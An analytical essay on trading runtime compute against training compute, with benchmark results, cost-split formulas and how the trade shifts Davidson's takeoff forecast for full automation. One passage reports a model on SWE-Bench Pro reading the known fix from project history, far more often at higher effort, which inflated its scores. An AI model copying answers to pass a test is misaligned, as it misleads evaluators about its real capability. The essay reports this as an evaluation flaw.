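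How much training longer thinking can replace also varies between tasks. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on the same day, having used nine times as much compute to train the larger model. Ruiloba Portilla compared them at low, medium and high thinking effort. On SciCode, a hard test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as many points per extra token as the smaller one. On tau2-bench, an easier test, the smaller model gained at least as much as the larger one. Longer thinking therefore seems to replace less training on hard tasks.

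### Where the gains flatten

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested how long extra thinking keeps helping. Working mainly at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), they gave six models far more tokens than evaluators usually allow on five benchmarks. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of expert-level maths problems, though they used only twelve of the problems. Raising it from 64,000 to 5 million tokens also added about 12 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions.

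Extra tokens raised scores much less on two other benchmarks. Evaluators already allow up to 16 million tokens on SWE-Bench Pro, a software benchmark, and nearly doubling that limit added 0.3 points. On the medical benchmark HealthBench, going from 16,000 to 10 million tokens also added 0.3 points. On hacking challenges, by contrast, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens.

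Long tasks need many tokens even when the model works efficiently. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that a task typically uses thousands of tokens if it would take a person a minute, millions if it would take an hour, and billions if it would take a week. On hacking challenges, the best models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 2 hours when limited to 2.5 million tokens, and on tasks that take about 14 hours when the limit was raised to 50 million.

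Much of the extra compute used at runtime goes into larger tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons why runtime costs are rising. Models are taking on larger tasks, which would also cost more to give to a person, and they are using more compute relative to the cost of paying a person to do the same task. A forecaster can estimate how much training the extra compute replaces only by comparing runs on the same task.

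Effort settings make this easier to study because researchers can run one model on the same tasks with different amounts of thinking. Three benchmarks from autumn 2026 give quite different results. *cua-speedrun* (2026) tests models on operating a computer, *Argo-Bench* (2026) on long data-analysis jobs of the kind large companies need, and *LOLPlay* (2026) on playing League of Legends in real time. The table shows average scores for the first two and the percentage of tasks completed for *LOLPlay*.

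| Task | Model | Low effort | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating a computer | GPT-5.6 Luna | 61.8 | 75.6 | 81.6 |
| Company data work | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 18.3 | 26.9 | 26.2 |
| Company data work | Qwen 3.8 Max | 21.1 | 26.3 | 24.4 |
| Real-time game | GPT-6 Astra | 25.0 | 25.0 | 16.7 |
| Real-time game | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.6 | 2.8 | 0 |

In the game, a better decision can arrive too late to be useful, and GPT-6 Astra took more than twice as long to respond at high effort as at low. On the data work, the stronger GPT-6 and Claude models did better than the two in the table. They improved with every increase in effort, and the step from high to extra-high still added between 1.9 and 11.5 points. *Argo-Bench* suggests that the weaker models may lose track of the objective as their search results pile up.

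Some models also do best below the maximum effort setting on other long, loosely specified tasks. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), where agents have to improve a language model by training it further, GPT-5.1 Codex Max did best at medium effort. At high effort it used almost twice as many tokens and more often had to condense its record of earlier work to make room, which the researchers think hurt its results. Its successor, GPT-5.3 Codex, did better at high effort than at medium but used 2.8 times as many tokens. Claude Fable 5 did best in a simulation of running a vending-machine business when set to high effort, a setting below the maximum, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model.

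Gains can flatten on maths and programming too. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models at each of their effort settings on maths, science and programming tasks. Models usually solved more tasks in total at higher effort. But GPT-5.6 Sol completed 76 of 89 command-line tasks at high effort and 73 at extra-high, losing eight it had solved at high effort and gaining five. This looks more like a plateau than a real decline, because the researchers ran each of these tasks only once per setting, and in a separate test with repeated runs, such losses were about as common as chance would produce.

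On tasks that a model could solve at every effort setting, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. Turning reasoning off could also raise the cost. GPT-5.6 Luna cost 4.6 times as much without reasoning as it did at low effort, and took 21.5 steps on average instead of 5.4 on the same tasks.

Some of the apparent benefit of thinking longer on SWE-Bench Pro came from looking up the solution. The benchmark tests whether models can fix real software, and the project's history sometimes contains the fix. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol read the fix on 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at extra-high effort. When they removed the history and restricted internet access, its success rate at extra-high effort fell from 77% to 59%. An exchange rate between runtime and training compute calculated from the original scores would have counted some of this copying as a substitute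 for training.

### How much depends on checking

Reliable feedback makes long runs much more productive on some tasks. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit as many answers as they liked, sometimes telling them whether each answer was right and sometimes only that it had been saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25 points with feedback and 9 without. On SWE-Bench Pro, they added 16 points with feedback and 13 without. Feedback made no statistically clear difference on the other three benchmarks.

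Even the results without feedback depend on a checker, because the researchers gave credit if any of the submitted answers was right. A user who doesn't know the right answer has to choose among them. When the researchers scored only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. On HealthBench, models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

The same generous scoring makes many short attempts look better than one long attempt. Splitting the largest token budget into ten attempts raised the average success rate on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%, but only from 62.5% to 65.3% on FrontierMath. Newer models generally gained less from splitting because they make better use of a single long attempt, and three of them did worse on FrontierMath.

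If a reliable check is available, an operator can avoid paying for long thinking on every task. Sun and colleagues ran each model at its lowest effort first, then at its highest only if the answer failed an outside check. This solved at least as many tasks as always using the highest effort, for every model and benchmark. For GPT-5.6 Sol on the command-line tasks, success rose from 83.0% to 88.6% and cost fell by 17%. Part of the improvement comes from the second attempt. Many jobs have no such check, and when models had to choose an effort level from the task description alone, they did not consistently do better than random choice.

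*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. In its simplified model, extra samples are a better use of compute than extra training if the judge of the answers is good and the task is easy enough. This advantage shrinks as the task gets harder.

The benefit of longer thinking also depends on what the model knows, since thinking can't supply a fact it never learned. In *GIM* (2026), raising the thinking budget from medium to high improved models' measured ability about twice as much on logical reasoning as on world knowledge (0.26 against roughly 0.12 on the benchmark's scale). Letting a model look things up may help more. In *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (2025), researchers gave a small model access to documents from training datasets and had it vote among several answers. Together, these raised its score on a broad multiple-choice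 exam as much as training with at least eleven times the compute.

Early reasoning models showed almost no improvement over ordinary ones at creative writing or at guessing where a photo was taken. Epoch AI found essentially no gain on about a tenth of the benchmarks it examined. It warned that this small share may make reasoning look more widely useful than it is, because benchmarks tend to use questions whose answers are easy to check.

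### The cheapest split

A developer that can trade training compute against runtime compute has to decide how much of each to buy. In Epoch AI's article on allocating compute, Ege Erdil, a researcher there, worked out the cheapest split.

Let T be the training compute and I the total compute used to run the model for all its users. Suppose β OOMs of extra training save α OOMs of runtime compute. The developer can then multiply T by 10^(βt) and I by 10^(−αt), for a small number t, without changing how well the model performs. The total becomes:

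10^(βt) × T + 10^(−αt) × I

If the original split already gave the lowest total, no small change in either direction can reduce it, so the total's slope at t = 0 must be zero. The slope is proportional to βT − αI, so βT = αI. Training's share of the total, T/(T + I), is then α/(α + β).

If one OOM of extra training saves one OOM of runtime compute, α and β are both 1 and the best share for training is one half. If half an OOM of extra training saves one OOM of runtime compute, α is 1 and β is 0.5, so the best share is 1/1.5, or two thirds.

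Suppose a developer in the second situation has 300 units of compute and splits them equally. It could raise training compute by 0.1 OOMs, from 150 to about 189 units, and cut runtime compute by 0.2 OOMs, from 150 to about 95. The model would perform as well as before with a total of 283 units. If the developer had started with 200 units for training and 100 for runtime, the same change would raise the total to 315.

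The ratio α/β is the exchange rate, so the formula shows how much uncertainty about that rate affects the best split of compute. Rates from 0.6 to 2.6 put the best share for training between 37% and 72%. The best split would give one use more than ten times as much compute as the other only if the rate were above 10 or below 0.1.

OpenAI's spending in 2024 fits the formula only loosely. By the estimates in the first section, running models cost almost four times as much as the final training runs for released models, but research and development compute as a whole cost nearly three times as much as running models. Whether OpenAI spent more or less on training than the formula implies depends on how much of its experimentation counts as training.

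The formula applies to total runtime compute, so the best amount of thinking per task depends on how many tasks the model will do. With more users, a developer should train the model more and have it think less about each task, because training costs the same however many people use the model, while the developer pays for runtime compute on every use. However, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* points out that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly. The developer also has to guess future demand before training starts. If the developer has already made its model as small as it can without losing quality, extra training may no longer reduce runtime costs, and the calculation would then not work.

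### One training run serves every copy

The exchange rate also affects how much AI output grows with the supply of chips. A single training run serves every copy of a model, whereas a company has to train each new employee. Epoch AI argues that this gives AI increasing returns to scale, meaning that doubling compute more than doubles output.

The argument rests on two assumptions about output, f(T, I), where T is again training compute and I is runtime compute. The first is that doubling I doubles output, because the same chips and model can simply run twice as many copies. The second is that dividing T by any factor x and multiplying I by x^c leaves output unchanged, where c is the exchange rate. Choosing x = T reduces training to one unit, which gives:

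f(T, I) = f(1, I × T^c)

Under the first assumption, output is then proportional to I × T^c. If c is 1, doubling both kinds of compute quadruples output. Doubling runtime compute doubles output, and doubling training compute doubles it again because the better-trained model gets twice as much done with the same runtime compute. If c is 1.2, the Hex rate, output would grow 4.6-fold, and if c is 0.6, it would triple.

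Human economies can also have increasing returns, because more researchers produce better technology that everyone can use. AI would benefit from this too, but in Epoch AI's argument, output more than doubles even if nobody discovers a better algorithm. In a toy economy where AIs make computer chips and use them all to train and run more AI, growth keeps accelerating. The toy economy leaves out a lot, including chips wearing out and the possibility that extra workers are less useful than the first ones.

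For this, the trade only has to work while the ratio of training to runtime compute stays within fixed bounds, since a developer that doubles both keeps the ratio the same. But the returns must end at some point, because every product takes some minimum amount of compute and further training eventually stops improving the model at a given task.

The second assumption is harder to defend for some kinds of work. It treats a less trained model as merely slower, always able to produce the same output with enough runtime compute. On HealthBench, about 600 times as many tokens added only 0.3 points. If a better-trained model gives better medical advice, the weaker one may not be able to match it with any number of extra tokens, and the formula can't predict how much the extra training is worth.

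## What happens to Davidson's forecast when runtime compute can replace training?

In 2023, Davidson expected developers to make up for insufficient training compute by using more runtime compute, and he included an option for this in the FTM. He estimated that this could shrink the training run needed for full automation by 1 to 3 OOMs, possibly more. Turning the option on moves his best-guess date for full automation about five years earlier. The effect on the length of takeoff is probably much smaller.

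### How the option works

When Davidson's model allows runtime compute to replace training, surplus runtime compute lowers a task's training requirement, up to a cap. Otherwise, people still do the task if a training run falls even slightly short of the requirement, however many chips are free to run AIs.

The trade is easiest to see in a simple formula. Suppose a task has a training requirement R and a runtime requirement r for each worker, and the largest training run so far, T, is smaller than R. If the exchange rate is c, an AI from that run can still match a worker, but instead of r it needs:

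r × (R/T)^c

An AI with a tenth of the required training needs ten times the runtime compute if c is 1, and a hundred times if c is 2. If the cap on R/T is 1,000, an AI with less than a thousandth of the required training can't do the task however much runtime compute it uses.

Letting runtime compute replace training makes a big difference because the FTM has so much runtime compute to spare, enough to run about 10 trillion AGIs by the time of a 1e36 FLOP training run. In the LessWrong discussion of *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About AI Takeoff*, a commenter points out that, with the default settings, training an AGI takes about 13 OOMs more compute than running one for a working year of 250 eight-hour days. Even if the AGI needed a thousand times as much runtime compute, a year of its work would take only a ten-billionth of the compute used to train it.

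If runtime compute can replace training, less trained AIs could also automate all cognitive work by thinking for longer, before anyone trains an AGI. This is because Davidson specifies at one point that AGI can perform every cognitive task without trading runtime compute for training.

### Two examples with different exchange rates

In Davidson's main example, training AGI takes 1e36 2020-FLOP, but the largest training run so far has used 1e34. The developer has enough compute to run 100 billion such AGIs. It uses that compute to run the weaker AI instead, and because the weaker AI has had only a hundredth of the training, the developer perhaps gets the output of 1 billion AGIs. That would still be an enormous workforce, and it would arrive long before anyone could do a 1e36 run.

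The developer wouldn't need any extra chips for this, because the chips used for a four-month training run of 1e34 2020-FLOP can run 100 billion AGIs at 1e16 2020-FLOP/s each.

The example implies an exchange rate of 1, since using 2 OOMs less training compute reduces output by 2 OOMs. But Davidson also suggests that a developer might compensate for a training run that is ten times too small by giving the AI a hundred times the thinking time. If that means a hundred times the runtime compute, the exchange rate is 2. The AI from the 1e34 run would then need 10,000 times as much runtime compute as an AGI to do the same work, and the developer would get the output of 10 million AGIs instead of 1 billion.

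The two examples are closer if "thinking time" means the number of steps, because the less trained model is probably smaller and uses less compute per step. Under the Chinchilla rule, a hundred times as many steps would take about 32 times the compute, an exchange rate of 1.5. The *Takeoff speeds report* makes the same kind of conversion for Jones's Hex experiments. The better-trained model used 15 times less runtime compute, but it was probably about three times larger, so its thinking time was about 45 times shorter.

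Measured exchange rates run from about 0.5 to 2.5, so the evidence doesn't rule out either example.

### Why AI research comes first

How much training a developer can skip depends on how many people it wants to replace. If it uses only its training chips, making the training run ten times smaller means having ten times fewer chips, and each AI also needs c OOMs more compute. At 1e36, the training chips can run 10 trillion AGIs. After a run that is s OOMs smaller, they can do the work of this many:

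10^(13 − (1 + c)s)

With s = 2 and c = 1, this gives the 1 billion in Davidson's example. The table shows how many orders of magnitude smaller the training run could be before there were too few chips to replace everyone.

| Work to automate | Workers | c = 0.5 | c = 1 | c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI software research | 20,000 | 5.8 | 4.3 | 2.9 |
| Hardware research | 1 million | 4.7 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
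| All work | 3 billion | 2.3 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

The 20,000 is Davidson's guess at the number of good AI software researchers. The FTM starts with 16 million people in hardware research, but the *Takeoff speeds report* describes this as 10 to 100 times too many, so the table uses 1 million.

For the economy as a whole, runtime compute can replace 1 or 2 OOMs of training before the chips run out. A developer could also use chips from outside the training run, but with c = 1, ten times as many chips would let it skip only another half an OOM. These figures fit fairly well with Davidson's estimate of 1 to 3 OOMs.

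For AI software research, the developer has enough chips to skip far more training than that, so the cap will usually determine how much it can skip. A training run too small to automate the economy could therefore still automate AI research, which would speed up progress towards automating everything else.

There are other reasons to expect AI to automate research early. The FTM already gives research tasks slightly lower training requirements than tasks in the rest of the economy. Davidson says that by the time AI can readily automate 20% of economic tasks, it might have automated 40% of research tasks.

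In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, David Schneider-Joseph, who reviewed the report for Davidson, gives some reasons AI research might be automated early. It involves a lot of coding, which computers can sometimes check automatically, and benchmarks make progress fairly easy to measure. Longer thinking also replaces the most training on work that is easy to check. But he notes that AI research seems to take deep understanding and creativity, which could make it one of the last things to be automated.

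### Which forecasts include it

The main Monte Carlo forecast, with a median of 2043 for full automation, allowed runtime compute to replace training. Davidson lists this as one reason the median is ten years earlier than the one from Cotra's framework, even though both use the same distribution of training requirements. He also tested how sensitive takeoff speed was to the cap, which only makes sense when this substitution is allowed.

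Davidson's best-guess run, which reaches full automation in 2044 after a 5-year takeoff, seems not to have let runtime compute replace training compute. He says that adding this trade to his best-guess timelines speeds them up by five years. He also doesn't mention the trade when he explains why 2044 is six years earlier than Cotra's framework would give. His main reasons are that early AI speeds up research and economic growth (about 6 years) and that spending on training grows faster (about 2 years), though other factors partly offset these. With the trade included, the best-guess date would be about 2039.

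### An earlier date, but not necessarily a shorter takeoff

A speed-up of five years is about what one would expect from lowering the training requirement by about 2.5 OOMs, which is towards the upper end of Davidson's range. In his best-guess runs, full automation arrives in 2044 if AGI takes 1e36 FLOP to train and in 2038 if it takes 1e33, or about two years sooner for each OOM.

Longer thinking shortens takeoff if it brings the end forward more than the start. If it lowers the training requirements for 20% and 100% of tasks by the same number of orders of magnitude, the gap between the two requirements stays the same. AI then reaches both levels earlier, but takeoff might last about as long as before.

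Longer thinking could shorten takeoff if it helps more with the hardest tasks, and there is some reason to think it would. As AI goes from being able to do 20% of tasks to 100%, Davidson's training requirements rise by 4 OOMs but his runtime requirements rise by only 2. The chips used for the larger training run can therefore run about a hundred times as many AIs, or let them think for longer. But a developer that has already reached the cap on the easier tasks can't use the extra chips to skip any more training on the harder ones.

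The Monte Carlo results suggest a fairly small effect. Lowering the median training requirement from about 1e36 to 1e31 shortens the median takeoff from 2.9 years to 1.7, or about three months per OOM. If longer thinking works like a reduction of 1 to 3 OOMs, it would shorten takeoff by about three to nine months. This estimate is rough because a lower training requirement also tends to come with a smaller effective FLOP gap, and longer thinking may not shrink the gap.

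Davidson also explains the difference between his 5-year best guess and his 3-year median without mentioning the trade between runtime and training compute. He attributes about one year to smaller effective FLOP gaps in the random runs and another to the chance that research is easier to automate than the rest of the economy.

The cap ranks seventh in Davidson's list of the parameters that matter most for takeoff speed, which he made by moving one parameter at a time from a conservative value to an aggressive one. The trade still matters for the date, since five years is almost as much time as the FTM gains when early AI speeds up research and the economy.

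In the main Monte Carlo forecast, AI takes a median of 4.3 years to go from being able to automate 20% of research tasks to 100%, compared with 2.9 years for tasks in the general economy. In some runs, research is much easier to automate than the rest of the economy. By the time AI can automate 20% of the economy in those runs, it has already automated most research tasks, so it can do much of the research needed to automate the rest. If longer thinking automates research first, it should also shorten the economy's transition from 20% to 100%.

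### After AI has automated research

Training can also replace runtime compute, since a better-trained AI needs less of it. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson uses this to argue that AI progress is more likely to keep accelerating without new chips.

In his example, AGIs have 1,000 units of compute in each round. They use 500 to train the next AGIs and 500 to run them to do research. If each round of research makes AGIs twice as efficient to run but no easier to train, progress continues at a constant pace, because each improvement also takes twice as much work as the last.

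Suppose each round also makes training twice as efficient. The developer could train equally capable AGIs with 250 units and spend the other 750 on running them, which would triple the research. If it kept spending 500 units on training instead, the new AGIs would be more capable. They would do four times as much research if twice as much training halves the thinking needed for a given result. The next improvement takes only twice as much work, so progress speeds up.

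If runtime compute can't replace training, progress accelerates when doubling all the research done so far more than doubles the efficiency of running AIs. If it can, at an exchange rate of 1, the doublings of running efficiency and training efficiency only have to add up to more than one. Image-recognition data suggested that each doubling of research gave about 2.9 doublings for running and 3.2 for training. Davidson thought returns would be worse by the time of AGI, and the same discount would reduce these to about 1.1 and 1.2. At an exchange rate of c, the total is 1.1 + 1.2c, which is still 1.7 if c is 0.5.

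Davidson put the chance of acceleration at about 50% from efficiency gains in running AIs alone. Adding improvements that make AIs more capable, which include this effect, raised his estimate to about 85%. His final estimate of 65% allows for the possibility that progress depends on more chips for experiments or on ever larger models. The exchange rate in the example is close to the one from Hex, a board game, which he acknowledges is far from AI that can do every cognitive task.

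### Was it a mistake to leave the option off?

The version of the FTM that Schneider-Joseph reviewed had the option to trade runtime compute for training compute turned off. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, he rates this a high-severity problem because the results are very sensitive to the trade and developers would almost certainly make it. He was right that the forecast date is sensitive to it. The main Monte Carlo forecast has the option on, which largely resolves his objection, but the objection still applies to the best-guess date of 2044.

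Schneider-Joseph also disagreed with Davidson about how far runtime compute could substitute for training compute. Davidson had written that experiments usually support the substitution for at least a few orders of magnitude (OOMs), but no more without additional tricks, while theory seemed to allow it almost indefinitely. Schneider-Joseph saw no conflict between experiment and theory, because his mathematical analysis of one version of the substitution gave a limit of about 3 OOMs. Later measurements mostly support only 1 or 2, except where answers are easy to check. At two years per OOM, a limit of 1 instead of 3 would delay full automation by about four years.

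Replacing training with longer thinking also takes more time. An AI that has to do a thousand times as many steps in sequence must run a thousand times as fast to finish at the same time. Schneider-Joseph thought computers' speed would help here, and the *Takeoff speeds report* mentions an estimate that AGIs could think 1,000 times as fast as people. But the FTM already assumes that faster thinking makes AGIs ten times as productive at research, and an AI that uses its speed to make up for missing training has less of it left for getting more research done. Making many attempts in parallel avoids the delay, but somebody then has to pick the best one.

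### Would anyone pay for it?

Buyers may want only models that are cheap to run. If so, developers would replace less training with runtime compute than the option allows, and the forecast with the option turned on would be too early.

The *Takeoff speeds report* mostly leaves price aside because Davidson expected AI to be cheaper than people once it could do a task. He notes that an Nvidia A100 chip rented for about $1 an hour and delivered about 1e14 FLOP/s. A common estimate for the human brain is 1e15 FLOP/s, so matching it would cost about $10 an hour. But an AI that needed a hundred times as much compute would cost $1,000 an hour. In a footnote, Davidson accepts that the first AI able to do a valuable task might be very expensive to run. It would then make more sense to track when automation becomes profitable. He adds that heavy demand for chips could push prices up.

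Whether price is a problem depends on how hard AGI is to train. Suppose AGI takes 1e36 FLOP to train and somebody pays $100 billion for a 1e34 FLOP training run. At the same price per FLOP, running an AGI at 1e16 FLOP/s for a working year would cost about 70 cents. If the exchange rate is 1, the AI from the 1e34 run would need 100 times as much runtime compute to match the AGI, which would cost $72 a year. If the rate is 2, it would need 10,000 times as much, which would cost $7,200 a year, not much below the global average income of about $10,000.

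Runtime compute could become too expensive to substitute for training before the substitution reaches its cap. If $100 billion bought a training run of only 1e33 FLOP, a year's work would cost $7,200 at an exchange rate of 1 and about $7 million at a rate of 2. If AGI took only 1e30 FLOP to train but still needed 1e16 FLOP/s to run, an AI with a hundredth of the training would cost $72 million a year even at a rate of 1. Hardly anybody would pay that, although an AGI that took so little compute to train might well take less to run too.

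AI research is again a likely exception. Davidson expected "wake up" to be followed by heavy spending on running AIs that speed up hardware and software progress. A developer might pay for models to think for a very long time in its own research and sell only the cheaper models to everyone else.

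## Does the split still fit models trained to reason at length?

Under Davidson's basic split, a developer can sort the work its chips do into training and running, and the tasks a model can do depend only on its training compute. With reasoning models, the line between training and running is less clear, though still usable, but the claim that capability depends only on training compute is false.

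Davidson had little chance of predicting this from the data. He published his report in June 2023, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, recalls in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that OpenAI got its first convincing results on training reasoning models in the middle of that year.

### Running a model in order to train it

Developers train a reasoning model in two main stages. The first is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text and the 6ND formula gives the compute. The second is reinforcement learning, which typically works like this:

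1. The model writes several attempts at a problem, perhaps 16, each with its full chain of reasoning.
2. A program grades the attempts, for instance by comparing the final answer with the known one or by running tests on a piece of code.
3. The computer compares each grade with the average for that problem. It then adjusts the parameters so that the reasoning in the better attempts becomes more likely and the reasoning in the worse ones less likely.
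4. The updated model writes attempts at the next problems, and the cycle repeats.

In the first step, the model generates text just as it does when serving a customer. Suppose the model from the first section, which has a hundred billion parameters, writes 16 attempts of 10,000 tokens each. Writing them takes 2e11 FLOP per token, or 3.2e16 FLOP in total. Learning from them takes 6e11 FLOP per token, or 9.6e16 FLOP in total. Running the model therefore accounts for a quarter of the arithmetic. If the chips are half as efficient at running the model as at training it, running it takes 40% of the chip time.

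Hard problems further raise the share of arithmetic used to run the model. If the model solves a problem once in a hundred tries, all 16 attempts fail about 85% of the time. When every attempt gets the same grade, the comparison in step 3 leads to no adjustment. If the developer skips the update in those cases, running the model takes more than two thirds of the arithmetic.

Reinforcement learning also gets much less information out of each token than pretraining does. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* points out that picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, or about 11 after accounting for how common each token is. Pretraining can therefore teach a model at most that much per token, and usually less, since a good model can already partly predict the next token. A right-or-wrong grade carries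 at most one bit, even for an attempt 10,000 tokens long. Developers accept this because grades, unlike ordinary text, show which of the model's own ways of reasoning lead to correct answers.

Few developers publish how they divide training compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. In May 2025, Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends* described reinforcement learning as limited by the supply of useful environments, which are problems with a way to grade the answers. It expected developers to build more environments and soon use all the compute they had available for reinforcement learning. xAI's Grok 4, released that July, seems to fit this. According to a commenter in the online thread *tdko's shortform*, xAI acknowledged using similar amounts of compute for pretraining and reinforcement learning. If running the model took between a quarter and two thirds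 of the reinforcement learning compute, it took roughly an eighth to a third of Grok 4's total training compute.

### Reusing the reasoning

After using a model's attempts for one update, a developer can keep the best of them, called reasoning traces, and train the next model on them directly.

This can take little compute. Suppose the hundred-billion-parameter model writes ten solutions to each of a million problems, at 100,000 tokens per solution. Generating those trillion tokens takes 2e23 FLOP, about 3% of the 6e24 FLOP used to pretrain the model. If the developer keeps one solution per problem and trains a new model of the same size on them, the training takes another 6e22 FLOP.

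A forecaster can still sort this compute by its purpose. FLOP used to produce a model are training compute, even if the chips are generating text, and FLOP used to do someone's work are runtime compute. The first claim still holds under this definition, but 6ND no longer gives total training compute, and some compute counts as both. If an AI programmer fixes a customer's software and the developer later trains on the successful fix, the same FLOP did a job and produced training data.

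### A curve instead of a threshold

Simpler evidence contradicts the second claim. The same trained model can fail a task when it answers directly and succeed when it thinks for longer. Ability therefore depends on at least two quantities, training compute and the thinking multiplier.

Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) offers a rule of thumb for combining them:

effective OOMs = OOMs of pretraining + 0.7 × OOMs of runtime compute

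Under the rule, a model can do the task when T × M^0.7 is at least R, where T is pretraining compute, M is the thinking multiplier and R is the training requirement for a model that answers directly.

Suppose a model needs 1e26 FLOP of pretraining to do a task by answering directly. With ten times the thinking, 2e25 FLOP is enough, because the tenfold increase makes up for 0.7 OOMs of pretraining. With a hundred times the thinking, 4e24 is enough, and with a thousand times, 8e23. On a chart with OOMs of pretraining on the horizontal axis and OOMs of thinking on the vertical axis, these combinations lie on a straight line that slopes down to the right. Any model on or above the line can do the task. Davidson's single requirement is the point where the line meets the horizontal axis.

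The number 0.7 is Ord's rough summary of research suggesting that one more OOM of runtime compute often helps as much as 0.5 to 1 OOM of pretraining. It corresponds to an exchange rate of about 1.4, which is well within the range of later measurements. But Ord's references for the tradeoff are Jones's experiments with the board game Hex and a survey by Villalobos and Atkinson, and neither measured long chains of thought in language models. Ord also warned against relying too much on the formula, partly because the benefit of thinking varies between tasks.

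The formula sets no limit on how far runtime compute can substitute for training compute, which is a bigger problem than the exact slope. In Ord's example, a model trained with 1e24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the runtime compute performs like one trained with 1e27. The formula does give roughly that result (24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8), but the measurements in the earlier section showed longer thinking replacing nearly 3 orders of magnitude of training only where answers are easy to check. Ord acknowledged that many techniques plateau, and that giving a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times the compute might waste most of it.

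When real models' training compute is plotted against the tokens they use, those with equal scores fall along a curve that looks more like an L than a straight line. Ruiloba Portilla grouped models by training compute and by the number of tokens they used, then looked for groups with equal scores. On a test of reasoning over long documents, models trained with 1e23 to 1e24 FLOP needed about ten times as many tokens as models trained with 1e24 to 1e25 to reach the same score. The curve slopes in this range. It becomes vertical at lower training compute, where no number of extra tokens can make up for too little training, and flat at higher training compute, where more training no longer reduces the tokens needed.

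The limit on how much extra thinking can help matters most for forecasting automation. If a hundredfold increase in thinking is the most that helps in the example above, no model with less than 4e24 FLOP of pretraining can do the task, however many chips the developer has. The limit also changes over time. Ruiloba Portilla found that on most of the benchmarks studied, the number of tokens at which models scored best has grown since 2024, although the gain from each extra token hasn't consistently risen or fallen.

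### Thinking at deployment or during training

Ord wrote that developers might use a large increase in runtime compute either at deployment, whenever someone uses the model, or during training, to make a better model. These two uses affect the curve very differently.

In the deployment scenario, pretraining stays near the level of GPT-4 or improves slowly, and new abilities come from thinking for longer. Reinforcement learning teaches the model to use the extra time, but this training takes little compute and happens only once. Users choose how much thinking to buy for each task. They might pay for a thousand times the usual amount on a hard maths problem and none on a simple question, whereas a tenfold increase in pretraining makes every answer more expensive. A model could write trillions of tokens on a single important question, as many as it was pretrained on, without adding much to the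 project's total compute. The first AIs able to do a job might then be expensive to run, and a given set of chips would support fewer of them.

In the training scenario, developers have models think at length to produce better training data. This is easiest in maths and programming, where a computer can check the results. In other fields, a model could write many essays, revise each one several times and keep only the best. It could also read existing human text and throw out the worst.

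In a more ambitious version, the developer lets a model think for a long time, trains a new model to reach the same answers without the thinking, and then repeats both steps with the new model. Researchers call this iterated distillation and amplification. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned this way in 2017. It started with a random neural network and played 25,000 games against itself, using a tree search to choose each move. Training then adjusted the network to predict the moves the search had chosen, and the improved network guided the next round of searches. By Ord's count, there were about 1,160 rounds.

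Within 72 hours, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. It stopped improving after 40 days. With search, its Elo rating was 5,185, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. Without search, the final network was still rated 3,055, about the level of a human professional.

The main reason to doubt that capable AI will stay expensive to run is that results that take a lot of thinking today can be used to train a model that later gets them with less thinking. AlphaGo Zero supports this argument. In the trillion-token example, if training on the traces cut the thinking for a typical job from 100,000 tokens to 10,000, the developer would recover the compute after about 14 million jobs. At the output Epoch AI estimated for 2025, GPT-5 would complete that many 100,000-token jobs in less than two hours.

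But AlphaGo Zero also shows the limit of the reply. Even at the end of training, the network without search was 2,130 Elo points below the same network with search, so it would almost never win a game between them. The network had learned enough from search to match a professional without it, but most of the program's superhuman strength still came from searching during the game. Go also has exact rules and a clear winner, so every round of training got reliable feedback. Ord thought the process might work for language models in maths and programming but not elsewhere, or might stop early.

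The evidence from language models is indirect. Ruiloba Portilla calculated that the cost of running a standard set of benchmarks at a given level of performance falls about 73-fold a year. That figure is uncertain, because averaging the same data another way and leaving out one extreme case gives 27-fold. Cheaper chips and better algorithms also account for some of the fall. Still, traces that were expensive to produce in 2024 cost little now, and Ruiloba Portilla concludes that the preconditions for the loop are in place, though no one can tell from public data whether any developer is running it. Small models may also be limited in how much they can learn from the traces. Ruiloba Portilla cites Huang and colleagues, who found that models below a certain size can't learn rare and complex tasks even with unlimited data.

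### Pretraining has not stalled

Ord wrote in February 2025, when unnamed employees of the leading companies were telling reporters that pretraining much beyond GPT-4 brought only modest gains. If that had continued, forecasts would have had to rely heavily on thinking time for further gains in ability. OpenAI's data now show that more pretraining still makes models more capable.

Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) reports how well OpenAI's models predict text after pretraining and before any reinforcement learning. The measure is log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, and a lower value means better prediction. Raschka's *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) explains how it is calculated. A researcher takes text the model hasn't seen, looks up the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, takes the negative natural logarithm of each, and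 averages the results.

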